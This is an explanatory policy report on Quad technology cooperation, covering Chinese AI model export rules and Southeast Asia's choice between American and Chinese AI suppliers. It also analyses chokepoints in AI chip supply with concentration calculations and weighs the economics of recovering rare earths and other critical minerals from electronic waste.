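| Use a new model that its developer plans to release openly | Simplified licence for the developer |
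| Install an unpublished model of two trillion parameters on its own servers | Full licence |
| Install a model trained on China's most sensitive data | Ban |

Size alone would not stop a company from sharing a model. 荣 expected the open versions of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max to face no real restriction, although both models exceed two trillion parameters. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is just as large, but Baidu would need a licence to install it abroad because its weights are secret.

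Companies have had to register certain transfers since 16 October, although the public consultation ran until 15 November. Citing 玉渊谭天, an account linked to the state broadcaster, *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax quickly completed their registration for open release and overseas licensing. The account's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* described licences for open-source releases as nearly automatic.

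Officials also said that the draft did not target any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. 玉渊谭天 contrasted this with American rules that sort countries into groups, but the same account also said that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would get extra help with some technology exports, which weakens the contrast.

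The main risk for countries that rely on free Chinese models is losing access to future ones. Beijing cannot recall weights already downloaded, but it can delay or block the next release. Reuters reported in July 2026 that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne. A ministry that plans around free Chinese models should check that the last one it downloaded would still meet its needs if it could not get a newer one.

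### What Japan, India and Australia offer on their own

The other three Quad members have less to sell in frontier AI, but each offers something that the United States does not. Japan is a large lender in Southeast Asia and has made soft loans for railways, ports and power stations there for decades. In October 2025 its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed an AI "co-creation" initiative with ASEAN.

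India's most useful export may be public software. Researchers in Bangalore developed MOSIP, an open-source system for national identity records, and the Philippines has used it for its national ID. A government can inspect the code and hire someone else to maintain it. Indian engineers also have long experience of making digital services work cheaply in many languages. Under a programme begun in 1964, India pays for foreign officials to attend short courses.

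Australia concentrates on finance and on its nearest neighbours. It has a A$2 billion facility for investment in Southeast Asia and a A$4 billion facility, mostly loans, for infrastructure in the Pacific. Both could help finance the power and connectivity that AI needs, though neither is specifically for AI. If the four governments coordinated, an Australian loan could pay for a cable, an Indian team could adapt an identity system, and the Quad's grant could pay for staff training.

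### Which models and clouds people use

No single figure shows whether Southeast Asia runs on American or Chinese AI. The best-known counts from 2025 and early 2026 measure different things:

- **Use of one American chatbot.** In September 2025 Anthropic compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age people. Singapore used Claude about 4.6 times as much as its population would predict, and Indonesia about 0.36 times. The figures do not cover rival products.
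- **Use of any AI.** Microsoft estimated that about 61% of working-age people in Singapore used AI in the second half of 2025. It started from data on its own products and adjusted for the devices and internet access in each country.
- **Developers' purchases.** OpenRouter, a service that connects programmers to many models, found with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that Singapore accounted for about 9% of its traffic, second to the United States. Chinese open models handled about 13% of traffic worldwide in an average week of the year to late 2025. The country figures follow billing addresses, so they include foreign companies that pay through Singapore.
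- **Downloads.** Longpre and colleagues, in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), found that Chinese developers had narrowly overtaken American ones in downloads of open models from the Hugging Face website, with about 17% against 16% over a year. Their count is worldwide, and one user may download a model many times.

The last two figures suggest that Chinese models have become popular with software developers. They do not measure use by ordinary people or ministries. If an Indonesian hospital runs a downloaded model on its own servers, for example, none of these counts include the hospital's daily use.

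Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated from revenue that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had a little over 60% of the world cloud market in late 2025. Chinese providers earn most of their money at home, so this worldwide figure is also a poor guide to their strength in Indonesia or the Philippines.

### How Indonesia combines suppliers

Indonesia has about 285 million people and a long tradition of avoiding alliances, which its diplomats call a "free and active" foreign policy. Its companies can choose among three American and three Chinese clouds without sending their data abroad. Alibaba opened data centres there in 2018, Google in 2020, Amazon and Tencent in 2021, Huawei in 2022 and Microsoft in 2025.

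GoTo, which runs the ride-hailing app Gojek, took its AI models mainly from the United States and much of its computing from China. In November 2024, it and the telecoms company Indosat launched Sahabat-AI, a family of Indonesian-language models. The developers started from open-weight models by Google and Meta, used work by the government-backed programme AI Singapore, and trained with Nvidia's software. For its own apps, GoTo signed agreements with Alibaba's and Tencent's cloud businesses.

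Developers can also change the base model they build on. AI Singapore built versions of its Southeast Asian model on Google's Gemma and, in late 2025, on Alibaba's Qwen. A developer that keeps its own language data can switch in months.

The government has less freedom in choosing suppliers because a 2019 regulation generally requires public bodies to keep their data in Indonesia, which favours suppliers with local data centres. But storing data in the country does not make it secure. In June 2024 criminals encrypted data at a temporary national data centre in Surabaya, disrupting more than 200 public agencies. Officials admitted that most of the data there had no backup, and better backups would have helped more than switching to a supplier from another country.

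Indosat also shows how the American ownership test could work. Companies from Qatar and Hong Kong jointly control it under the 2022 merger that created it. The Hong Kong company's indirect stake was about 33%, so Indosat would probably pass as a local partner in an American package. If the stake had been above 50%, and Washington counted Hong Kong as part of China, Indosat could not take part.

Countries have the least flexibility over chips. Since November 2026 Washington has required a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but has exempted American-owned companies that meet reporting rules, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre near Jakarta more easily than Indosat can. The rule pushes Indonesia towards renting computing power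 from American companies, although its own planners want more control and in 2025 proposed a sovereign AI fund to pay for development at home.

### Would Quad aid reduce dependence?

Supporters argue that a country with a second supplier can bargain with the first. If the only affordable offer comes from Huawei, a ministry has to accept Huawei's price and conditions. A Quad-funded alternative could improve those terms even if the ministry stays with Huawei. Trained officials and good language data also remain useful whichever supplier the ministry chooses.

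One objection to buying American AI is that a ministry would swap dependence on Beijing for dependence on Washington, and some supporters of the American program nearly concede this. *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, says that a country running its hospitals or power grids on American AI also adopts American standards and can hardly change vendors once the systems are built. The article gives this as a reason to sell American systems quickly, but a buyer could take it as a reason to slow down.

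Japan, India and Australia can widen the choice of lenders, trainers and software, but none of them makes a full substitute for Nvidia's chips. If all four Quad members pay for services that run on those chips, US export rules apply whichever member leads the project.

Many governments in the region would rather keep both the United States and China as options. In March 2024 Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, complained of "China-phobia" in the West and said his country's friendship with the United States and Australia should not stop it from being friendly to China. Kuik Cheng-Chwee, a political scientist at the National University of Malaysia, calls this behaviour hedging. In *The Essence of Hedging* (2008) he described states that deliberately pursue policies with opposite effects so that a loss on one side does not ruin them.

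Countries find it harder to avoid choosing between the United States and China when both are watching. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced an AI project using Huawei chips and DeepSeek's model. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later, after American officials had noticed, and the trade ministry described the project as a private venture.

Opinion also varies greatly between countries. In a 2025 survey by Singapore's ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, about 52% of respondents would side with the United States and 48% with China if ASEAN had to choose. In Indonesia 72% chose China, while in the Philippines 86% chose the United States. The institute surveyed about 2,000 officials, academics, business people and others with an interest in regional affairs, and asked about alignment in general. An AI offer that excludes Chinese technology would probably be more welcome in the Philippines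 than in Indonesia.

The objection is strongest for computing and weakest for training. Suppose the Quad gives a ministry $3 million of American cloud services over three years. In the fourth year the ministry would have to pay $1 million itself, and its software may work only with that provider. If the Quad instead spends the money on Lao medical recordings, staff and an open-weight model, the ministry can move to another cloud when the price rises. The Quad could test this before the grant ends by asking the ministry to run its system on a second provider's servers for a week.

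## Finding weak points in the supply of chips and AI hardware

In Atlanta, the four Quad governments' ministers announced an effort to find chokepoints in the supply of advanced chips and AI hardware before they cause disruption. Nearly every cloud company outside China relies on AI chips from one manufacturer in Taiwan, so a ministry that moves its software to another cloud will usually still depend on that manufacturer. The Quad governments depend on it too.

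The ministers described the plan only briefly. The fullest press accounts of the release, by Jha and 日本時事新聞, included no method, list of participating agencies or companies, or deadline. It is also unclear whether the governments will publish their findings.

The Quad has looked for weak points in its chip supply at least once before. In 2022 its leaders announced that they had "mapped the Quad's capacity and vulnerabilities" in semiconductors, according to InnovationAus' *Quad countries finish mapping critical minerals vulnerabilities*. A working group on emerging technology did the mapping, and the governments did not publish the map.

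A map from early 2022 would be badly out of date. ChatGPT appeared that November, and demand for AI chips soon ran into limits that few people had worried about. In September 2023 Mark Liu, then chairman of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, said his company was short of capacity to package AI chips, not to make them. The ministers therefore had a good reason to repeat the exercise, and would have one to update it every year.

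### How to find a chokepoint

An analyst starts by listing the stages of production and what each one needs. This is hard because a company usually knows its own suppliers but not the companies that supply them. A server maker may buy from five circuit-board companies without knowing that all five buy their glass fibre from the same factory.

The next job is to measure how concentrated each stage is. Economists often use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares:

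HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the largest company's share in per cent, s₂ the second largest's, and so on. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten companies of equal size score 1,000. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

The table applies the formula to contract chipmaking, in which a company manufactures chips that others design. The revenue shares are estimates by the research firm TrendForce for the third quarter of 2025.

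| Company | Home | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan | 71.0 | 5,041 |
| Samsung | South Korea | 6.8 | 46 |
| SMIC | China | 5.1 | 26 |
| UMC | Taiwan | 4.2 | 18 |
| GlobalFoundries | United States | 3.6 | 13 |
| Hua Hong | China | 2.6 | 7 |
| **Total** | | | **about 5,150** |

The remaining companies are too small to change the total much. A score of 5,150 is about what a market split evenly between two companies would have. It understates how concentrated AI chip production is, because TrendForce counted every kind of contract chip, including simple ones for cars and washing machines. TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips, and that share alone gives a score of 8,100.

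Analysts also have to decide whether to count companies or countries. The research firm Counterpoint estimated that in the second quarter of 2025 SK Hynix shipped 62% of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, while Micron shipped 21% and Samsung 17%. Counting companies gives an HHI of about 4,570. Counting countries gives about 6,680, because SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean. Which country to assign a company to also depends on the danger being considered. Micron is American and would have to obey an order from Washington, but an earthquake could hit its factories in Taiwan or Japan.

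Concentration does not matter much if buyers can replace a supplier quickly. Before Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine produced about half of the purified neon for chipmaking lasers. Its two main producers stopped work within weeks of the invasion. Chipmakers kept producing because they had stocks and found neon elsewhere.

Replacing a chip or memory factory takes much longer. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Even a company that already has a factory may need a long time to pass a customer's tests. Samsung reportedly took about 18 months to get one version of its high-bandwidth memory approved by Nvidia.

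Once officials know suppliers' market shares, stock levels and replacement times, they can estimate the effect of a stoppage. Suppose the world uses one million stacks of high-bandwidth memory a week and SK Hynix, with 62% of the market, stops production for 26 weeks. Suppose also that its rivals make an extra 100,000 a week and the industry has four million in stock. All these figures except the market share are assumptions.

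- The weekly gap is 620,000 − 100,000 = 520,000 stacks.
- The stock covers that gap for just under eight weeks.
- Over the full 26 weeks, buyers are short of 26 × 520,000 − 4,000,000 = 9.52 million stacks.
- At eight stacks a chip, the industry makes about 1.2 million fewer AI chips.

By the same calculation, halving the length of the stoppage would save about 850,000 chips, compared with 500,000 from doubling the stock.

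### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, combines two large pieces of silicon and eight stacks of memory in one package. Nvidia's newer chips go through the same stages.

Manufacturers make the silicon for chips by pulling a crystal from molten silicon in a quartz bowl. The bowl's lining has to be extremely pure, and most of the quartz that is pure enough comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped both mining companies there in September 2024, but they resumed within weeks, before the stoppage could hurt chip production. Two Japanese firms, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, make about half of the world's supply of wafers, which are sliced from the crystals.

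Nvidia designs the chip with American software and sends the design to TSMC. TSMC coats each wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical that comes mostly from Japan. A machine from the Dutch company ASML then projects the finest parts of the pattern onto the wafer in extreme ultraviolet light. No other company sells such a machine. TSMC repeats the cycle of coating, exposure and etching for dozens of layers, which takes months.

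SK Hynix and its rivals supply the memory as stacks of thin chips joined by tiny vertical connections. TSMC puts the memory and the processor side by side on a layer of very fine wiring so that data can move quickly between them. This is the packaging that Liu said was scarce in 2023. The finished assembly sits on a base whose insulating film comes almost entirely from Ajinomoto, a Japanese company. Taiwanese manufacturers, above all Foxconn, then build the chips into servers.

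Building a new factory can move the weak point to a later step in production. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer for this generation of chips from the Arizona factory, but it still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. The American company Amkor is building a packaging plant in Arizona, but planned to start production there only in 2028.

### Which stages the four countries control

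The shares in the table are approximate and mostly date from 2025.

| Stage | Leading supplier and rough share | Do Quad countries control it? |
|---|---|---|
| High-purity quartz | Sibelco and The Quartz Corp; most of the best grade | Yes: the mines are in the US, though the owners are European |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu and SUMCO; about half | Largely: Japan |
| Photoresist for advanced chips | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and others; about 90% from Japan | Yes: Japan |
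| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence; well over half | Yes: US |
| AI chip design | Nvidia; over 80% | Yes: US |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML; 100% | No: Netherlands |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC; about 90% | No: Taiwan, with some production in the US |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix; 62% | Partly: Micron is American |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC; nearly all of Nvidia's | No: Taiwan |
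| Insulating film | Ajinomoto; over 95% | Yes: Japan |
| Server assembly | Foxconn; about 40% | Partly: Taiwanese companies, with plants in the US |

The United States and Japan provide almost all of the Quad's strength in chips and AI hardware. India has a large share of the world's chip designers, many of them working for American companies, and Micron has built a plant in Gujarat to assemble and test memory. The Tata group is building India's first large chip factory, which will make older types of chip. Australia mainly contributes minerals.

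The United States also has some influence over stages it does not control. ASML makes the light source for its machines in San Diego, which has helped Washington press the Dutch government over where ASML may sell them.

This influence lets the four countries stop others from making advanced chips, but it does not let them make their own. A B200 needs every stage in the table, so if packaging in Taiwan stopped, Japan's dominance in photoresist would not replace any of the lost chips.

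The table also leaves out cheap parts, even though a shortage of them can stop production too. In October 2025 Honda cut car production in North America after a dispute between the Dutch and Chinese governments interrupted supplies from Nexperia, which makes simple chips that often cost a few cents. An AI server contains thousands of small components. 日本時事新聞 reported that the ministers limited their effort to *advanced* semiconductors and AI hardware. Officials who take that wording literally could miss this kind of weakness.

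### Getting data from companies

Officials can estimate market shares from public reports. For the stoppage test, they also need data on stocks, spare capacity and customers' orders, which companies guard closely. A chipmaker that reveals its orders may show rivals which products its customers are planning. If customers learn that it has spare capacity, they can demand lower prices.

The US Department of Commerce faced this problem during the chip shortage of 2021. It asked companies around the world to answer questions, including some about their largest customers, by 8 November. Answering was voluntary, but the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that she could find ways to compel companies to respond. More than 150 companies and other organisations replied, including TSMC, which did not disclose data on individual customers.

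In January 2022, the US Commerce Department reported that the median chip buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021. It could publish that figure because a median does not identify any company.

The European Union took a more forceful approach in its Chips Act of 2023, which lets the European Commission demand information from companies and fine those that deliberately give false answers. The Commission can use these powers only after EU governments have declared a chip crisis, so they are of little use for finding weak points early.

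Most agreements among the Quad countries have relied on goodwill. Japan and the United States promised in May 2022 to improve transparency and coordinate their response to shortages, according to *半導体協力基本原則* (2022), a one-page set of principles from Japan's industry ministry, METI. The Quad's own principles for critical technology supply chains have four pillars, which are security, transparency, autonomy and integrity, according to *重要技術サプライチェーンに関する原則の共通声明* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. All four countries also belong to the 14-member Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, whose supply chain agreement is meant to help members prevent and respond to disruption, according to *繁栄のためのインド太平洋経済枠組みに関する首脳声明* from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan.

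At their Wilmington summit in September 2024, the Quad's leaders welcomed a memorandum setting up a Semiconductor Supply Chains Contingency Network, through which the four countries would work together on supply risks, according to Informist's *Enhancing Resilience Quad announce co operation to address semiconductor supply chain risks* (2024). ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that a White House official expected the countries' commerce ministers to discuss chips at their first meeting in the coming months. The Biden administration left office four months after the summit, and there has been little public sign of the network since. 日本時事新聞's detailed account of the Atlanta release does not mention it.

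The four governments could still use the network for the new effort. Each could collect figures from its own companies under its own secrecy laws and share only the results. For example, Japan might tell the others that stocks of insulating film would last six weeks, without revealing which companies hold them.

Industry groups could also help find weak points. In August 2025, The Diplomat's *The Quad's Role Amid China-US Tech Competition* proposed a joint assessment of the four countries' readiness for AI. It suggested modeling the assessment on an earlier study of India's chip industry, which the US Semiconductor Industry Association had arranged with its Indian counterpart. Companies may speak more freely to their own association than to a ministry, but an association also has an interest in conclusions that lead to subsidies.

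Neither method gives the Quad reliable access to the companies that matter most. TSMC, ASML and SK Hynix are all based outside the four countries. Washington has the most leverage over them because they need American customers or technology, so the quality of the map may depend largely on how hard the United States is willing to press them. Japan and the United States could also ask South Korea for help. The three countries' ministers agreed in June 2024 to work on making chip supply more resilient, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

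### Pax Silica

Pax Silica includes some countries that are not in the Quad. The State Department launched the coalition in December 2025 and included energy and logistics in its scope, according to Jiji Press' *U.S. to Form Supply Chain Coalition with Japan, Others*.

The United States, Japan, Australia, Israel, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom signed the founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, chaired the meeting. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026.

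India was the only Quad member missing from Pax Silica at the start, and opposition politicians there criticised the government over the absence. The US ambassador announced in January that Washington would invite India, and it signed on 20 February 2026, during the AI summit in New Delhi. By May the Quad's ministers were calling Pax Silica "a pillar of our shared economic security agenda", according to ANI's *Quad unveils new push on critical minerals, AI, energy security*.

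The members agreed to reduce risky dependence on single suppliers, look for joint investments, and protect sensitive technology and infrastructure from countries they distrust. The founding declaration creates no legal obligations, common fund or quotas for buying from one another.

The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 made one of these aims more specific. The United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed it at a retreat that Helberg convened. The Hitavada reported that, under their common framework, the technologies that need protection include goods, software, materials, know-how and manufacturing capability. A technology can qualify if a hostile government could gain a military advantage by stealing it, or if acquiring it would give anyone too much economic leverage.

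Protecting sensitive technology from theft overlaps with the Quad's chokepoint plan, but each needs its own list. Spruce Pine quartz is a possible chokepoint, though a thief would gain little from stealing it. A military chip design may need strict protection even if several factories could make the chip. Officials could survey companies once for both lists. The ministers in Atlanta linked their AI assistance to Pax Silica, according to *Quad calls out export curbs, Strait of Hormuz closure* (2026), a Hindustan Times report. The press accounts do not describe a similar link for the chokepoint work.

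South Korea's membership fills the Quad's largest gap in memory chips. But neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands signed the San Francisco Declaration, and without them the coalition lacks advanced lithography and most advanced fabrication and packaging. One likely reason for Taiwan's absence is that none of the ten signatories formally recognises it as a state. Taiwan instead signed a joint statement with the United States in January 2026 supporting Pax Silica's principles. In June a senior American diplomat again urged "trusted partners" to keep control of advanced chips and AI infrastructure (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit*, 2026).

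### Would a map make supply safer?

Adding a second supplier takes more than mapping the supply chain. The United States awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants for its Arizona factories, while the Quad ministers announced no money for acting on what they find. Governments may also decide that a second supplier costs too much. An advanced factory costs tens of billions of dollars and has to run nearly full to pay for itself, which is partly why the industry is concentrated.

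Defenders of the plan can answer that a survey and some remedies are cheap. If officials found only two weeks' stock of a film or chemical, they could ask companies to hold ten weeks' worth. Japan went further with photoresist when a state-backed fund bought JSR, one of the main producers, in 2024. A government has to know where the weak points are before it can choose between stockpiling, a subsidy and a takeover.

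Chinese critics object to the whole approach. *Quad's economic coercion claims slammed for double standards* (Deng and Chu, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quoted experts who warned against turning ordinary trade into a tool of geopolitical competition. Shalal reported that Rubio, answering a similar question in Atlanta, said the Quad was not "an anti-China or anti-anybody coalition", but added that the conduct at issue kept coming from "one country". His answer is hard to reconcile with Jiji Press's coverage of the launch of Pax Silica, which described blocking China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme as one purpose of closer cooperation. Looking for one's own weak points is still a normal precaution that China also takes.

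Quad members can also disrupt each other's supply, which is a more awkward problem for the group. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on the number of advanced AI chips that India could import. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. A complete map of India's supply risks would include American export policy, along with earthquakes in Taiwan and Chinese controls on minerals, but American officials may not want to sign a document that lists it.

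The map could also help an attacker by showing which factory to sabotage or which export to cut. Officials could reduce this risk by publishing scores for whole stages of the supply chain and keeping the names of plants secret. If they publish nothing, as in 2022, smaller manufacturers in India or Australia will not learn which of their own parts are at risk, and outsiders will not be able to tell whether the four governments did the work.

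## Recovering critical minerals from waste

The ministers in Atlanta attached no money to their search for weak points in chip supply, but they welcomed $10 million from the United States for a well-known one, China's dominance of rare earth refining. China produced 91% of the world's refined rare earths in 2024, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures cited in *When will the US take advantage of its above-ground mine?* (Shegerian, 2026). Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which are used in the strong magnets inside hard drives and electric motors. China has restricted exports of some of them. Shegerian's "above-ground mine" is the stock of old electronics that contain such metals. He has a commercial interest in the idea, as a co-founder of ERI, a large American electronics recycler.

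The US money is for facilities and infrastructure in India and ASEAN countries that recover minerals from discarded electronics and scrap. According to Jha, the ministers also welcomed private investment in collection networks, processing plants and refineries. They said they would explore simpler export and import procedures for recyclable materials, while applying existing regulations more firmly. Press accounts of the release do not name an American agency, a plant or a start date. If the money were split equally among India and ASEAN's eleven members, each country would get about $830,000.

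### How the Quad arrived at $10 million

Recovering minerals from electronic waste has been part of the Quad Critical Minerals Initiative since its launch in July 2025. In the Quad's fact sheet (2025), the four governments listed it alongside securing and diversifying supply and hoped that private companies would invest, but they gave no sum. Lee noted in the Associated Press report *US, Indo-Pacific Partners Agree to Critical Minerals Cooperation* that the ministers' statement contained no details of the initiative.

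Ten months later in New Delhi, the Quad governments gave the details in a framework text (2026), saying they intended to mobilise up to $20 billion for mining, processing and recycling. They counted "new and existing efforts", so part of the total may be spending that companies and agencies had already planned. The governments set no separate amount for recycling, and IANS's *Why Quad must back India in setting up industrial base* (2026) pointed out that they reserved nothing for processing in India either.

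The framework lists several ways to support a project:

- loans, guarantees, insurance and subsidies
- equity, meaning that a public body buys a share of the company
- offtake agreements, in which a buyer promises to take a plant's future output

The governments also agreed to consider "price mechanisms". A guaranteed minimum price, for example, could matter more to a recycler than a grant, because rare earth prices can halve within a couple of years.

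The recycling part of the framework mostly concerns the four Quad members, which planned to encourage investment in their own countries and simplify trade in waste and scrap among themselves. In Atlanta they extended the work to ASEAN countries, which have plenty of electronic waste but are not Quad members. The $10 million is 0.05% of the $20 billion ceiling.

### From an old hard drive to a rare earth oxide

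A recycler that wants the rare earths from a hard drive needs five steps:

1. A collector buys or picks up the drive. In India this is often a scrap dealer who goes from door to door.
2. A worker or machine opens the drive and takes out the magnets.
3. A shredder breaks up the rest. Magnets pull out the steel, and other machines separate aluminium, copper and plastic.
4. A chemical plant heats the rare earth magnets until they lose their magnetism, dissolves them in acid and adds another chemical that makes the rare earths settle out. Heating the solid leaves a mixed rare earth oxide.
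5. A refinery separates the mixture into individual rare earths. They are so alike chemically that it may have to repeat the same separation step hundreds of times.

Another factory then has to turn the oxide into metal and the metal into magnets. Some companies skip most of this by exposing old magnets to hydrogen, which crumbles them into a powder that can go straight into new ones. This works best when the recycler has a clean batch of similar magnets.

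Few companies do all five steps. Under one agreement, ERI collects and prepares old magnets at its eight American recycling centres, and ReElement Technologies refines them into pure oxides (ERI, 2025).

The later steps are often the bottleneck, even in the United States. Quinn (2026), in *American Battery granted export license for $100M in black mass*, reported that a Nevada company had obtained a US licence to export black mass, the metal-rich powder from shredded lithium batteries. The company said American collection and shredding had grown faster than the capacity to refine the powder. India and Southeast Asia could end up in the same position if donors paid only for shredders.

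### Which minerals pay for their own recovery

Recovering precious metals and copper pays best. A tonne of computer circuit boards holds roughly 200 grams of gold, worth about $25,700 at an assumed $4,000 an ounce. Britain's Royal Mint has built a plant to recover this gold that can process about 4,000 tonnes of electronic waste a year, according to AFP's *Britain's Royal Mint strikes gold in electronic waste* (2026). A plant planned for Texas in 2027 would focus on copper, according to Quinn's *Mint to separate critical minerals work into e-scrap, battery businesses* (2026).

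The percentages below are approximate and describe what a good plant can extract from material that reaches it.

| Mineral | Where it is found in waste | Plant recovery | Does recovery usually pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, silver, palladium | Circuit boards | Over 95% | Yes |
| Copper | Cables, motors, circuit boards | Over 95% | Yes |
| Cobalt and nickel | Lithium-ion batteries | About 95% | Often, depending on prices |
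| Lithium | Lithium-ion batteries | 80–90% | Sometimes |
| Rare earths | Magnets | About 90% | Mostly not |
| Gallium and germanium | Chips, LEDs, optical fibre | Varies widely | Rarely, from old products |

Gold is not on the US government's list of critical minerals. A plant in Malaysia or India could therefore make a good profit by recovering gold from circuit boards while doing little to reduce the dependence that worries the Quad. Some companies are trying to recover a wider range of metals from complex waste, but the technology is often at an early stage. *Startup from Penn State research to scale-up domestic critical mineral recovery* (Berard, 2026) describes one such project, which was still building its prototype in October.

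Rare earths have a high recovery rate in the chemical plant and a very low one overall. The UN-backed *Global E-waste Monitor 2024* estimated that recycling electronic waste met only about 1% of demand for them. The difference arises because most magnets never reach a chemical plant:

overall recovery = share collected × share of magnets removed × plant recovery

Suppose recyclers collect 40% of old electronics, remove a tenth of the magnets from them and lose 10% of that magnet material in the plant. They recover 0.40 × 0.10 × 0.90, or 3.6%, of the original magnet material. Raising the plant's recovery to 99% would increase this to only about 4%, while removing half of the magnets would increase it to 18%. Many owners demand that recyclers shred hard drives whole to destroy the data, but fragments of magnet then stick to the steel and are lost when it goes to a steelworks.

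### What the magnets in a tonne of hard drives are worth

A desktop-sized hard drive weighs about 600 grams and contains perhaps 15 grams of rare earth magnet. A tonne of these drives, about 1,667 of them, therefore contains about 25 kilograms of magnet. Neodymium and praseodymium, two rare earths that refiners usually sell together, make up about 29% of the magnet, or 7.25 kilograms. Converting them to oxide adds oxygen, which raises the weight to about 8.5 kilograms. After a 10% loss in the plant, the recycler has 7.6 kilograms of oxide to sell.

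The calculation uses a price of $110 a kilogram, the minimum that the US Defense Department guaranteed to the American miner MP Materials in July 2025. At that price, the oxide from a tonne of drives sells for about $840, or 50 cents a drive.

The cost depends mostly on labour. The table uses three minutes to remove the magnets from a drive, wages and related costs of $25 an hour in the United States and $2.50 in India, and $15 of chemical processing per kilogram of magnet. The last column is for electric car motors instead of drives, with each motor weighing 60 kilograms, containing 1.5 kilograms of magnet and needing an hour's work.

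| Per tonne | Drives, US | Drives, India | Car motors, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items to open | 1,667 | 1,667 | 17 |
| Hours of work | 83 | 83 | 17 |
| Labour | $2,080 | $210 | $420 |
| Chemical processing | $375 | $375 | $375 |
| Sale of oxide | $840 | $840 | $840 |
| **Result** | **−$1,615** | **+$255** | **+$45** |

The American recycler would lose money on drives, while the Indian one would make a small profit before paying for transport, buildings and the drives themselves. At $55 a kilogram, close to the market price in 2024, the Indian recycler too would lose money, at $165 a tonne. Motors are more profitable than the table shows because their magnets often contain dysprosium, which sells for several times as much, but few electric cars in India or Southeast Asia are old enough to scrap.

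Machines could change the American result. In April 2025 Western Digital and Microsoft reported that they and two recyclers had recovered rare earths from more than 20 tonnes of shredded data-centre equipment without taking the drives apart by hand. Their acid-free process recovered about 90% of the rare earths.

A recycler can also cover some of its costs by selling the aluminium and gold in the same drives. But it can earn most of that money without removing the magnets, so it will remove them only if they bring in more than the extra work costs. India's rules add little incentive to do so. Since 2023 they have required electronics producers to pay for recycling, but the certificates that prove it initially covered only iron, copper, aluminium and gold.

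### How much waste there is

The *Global E-waste Monitor* put India's electronic waste at about 4.1 million tonnes in 2022. Southeast Asia produced a similar amount, nearly half of it in Indonesia. India's government estimated far less, 1.75 million tonnes in the year to March 2024, because it included only the products listed in its rules. It reported that recyclers had processed about 43% of that amount. Informal workshops handle much of the rest and keep few records, so nobody knows how many magnets they receive.

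Cyclic Materials, a Canadian company, designed a magnet recycling plant in Ontario to process 500 tonnes of magnet-rich material a year. Supplying it with magnets from hard drives alone would require 33 million drives a year. By the earlier calculation, the plant would then produce about 150 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium oxide a year, while the world uses roughly 100,000 tonnes. A plant of this size could supply a few magnet makers in an emergency but would hardly affect China's share of the market.

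### What $10 million would build

Cyclic Materials said its Ontario plant would cost $25 million and another in Arizona more than $20 million. The Arizona plant can take up to 25,000 tonnes of old components a year, according to a joint release by ERI and Cyclic Materials, but it mainly separates the magnets, and the chemical processing happens elsewhere. The entire American contribution for India and Southeast Asia would cover less than half the cost of either plant.

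The US government has spent more than that on single domestic projects. The Department of Energy gave $11.5 million to Amermin, which recycles worn-out industrial materials, according to the Mining.com report *Amermin, Ulterra take critical minerals recycling partnership global*. The department also awarded $67 million to ElementUSA and the Colorado School of Mines to recover rare earths from bauxite residue, the waste left over from making alumina. Refining from other raw materials can cost more. In *American Battery announces reinstated $57M grant from DOE*, Quinn (2026) put the cost of one commercial lithium refinery at $115 million.

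Money buys more in India, which weakens the comparison somewhat. Attero, one of the country's largest recyclers, announced in 2025 that it would spend 1 billion rupees, about $11 million, on a large expansion of its rare earth recycling. But India's own funding is much larger. In September 2025 its cabinet approved 15 billion rupees, roughly $160 million, in incentives for recycling critical minerals. That is about 16 times the US sum, which India would have to share with ASEAN. IANS put the budget of the country's wider critical minerals programme at 163 billion rupees over seven years.

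The best use of $10 million is probably the early, labour-intensive steps. At an assumed $500,000 each, it could equip 20 workshops to collect electronics and remove magnets safely. The earlier calculation suggests that removing more magnets would raise recovery far more than better chemistry would. The workshops would then need a buyer, which could come from another Quad country. USSC's *Operationalising the Quad Critical Minerals Initiative* argued that the four countries' economies complement one another well enough to build new supply chains. For example, Indian workers could remove the magnets, the Australian company Lynas could refine the rare earths at its plant in Malaysia, and Japanese companies could make new magnets.

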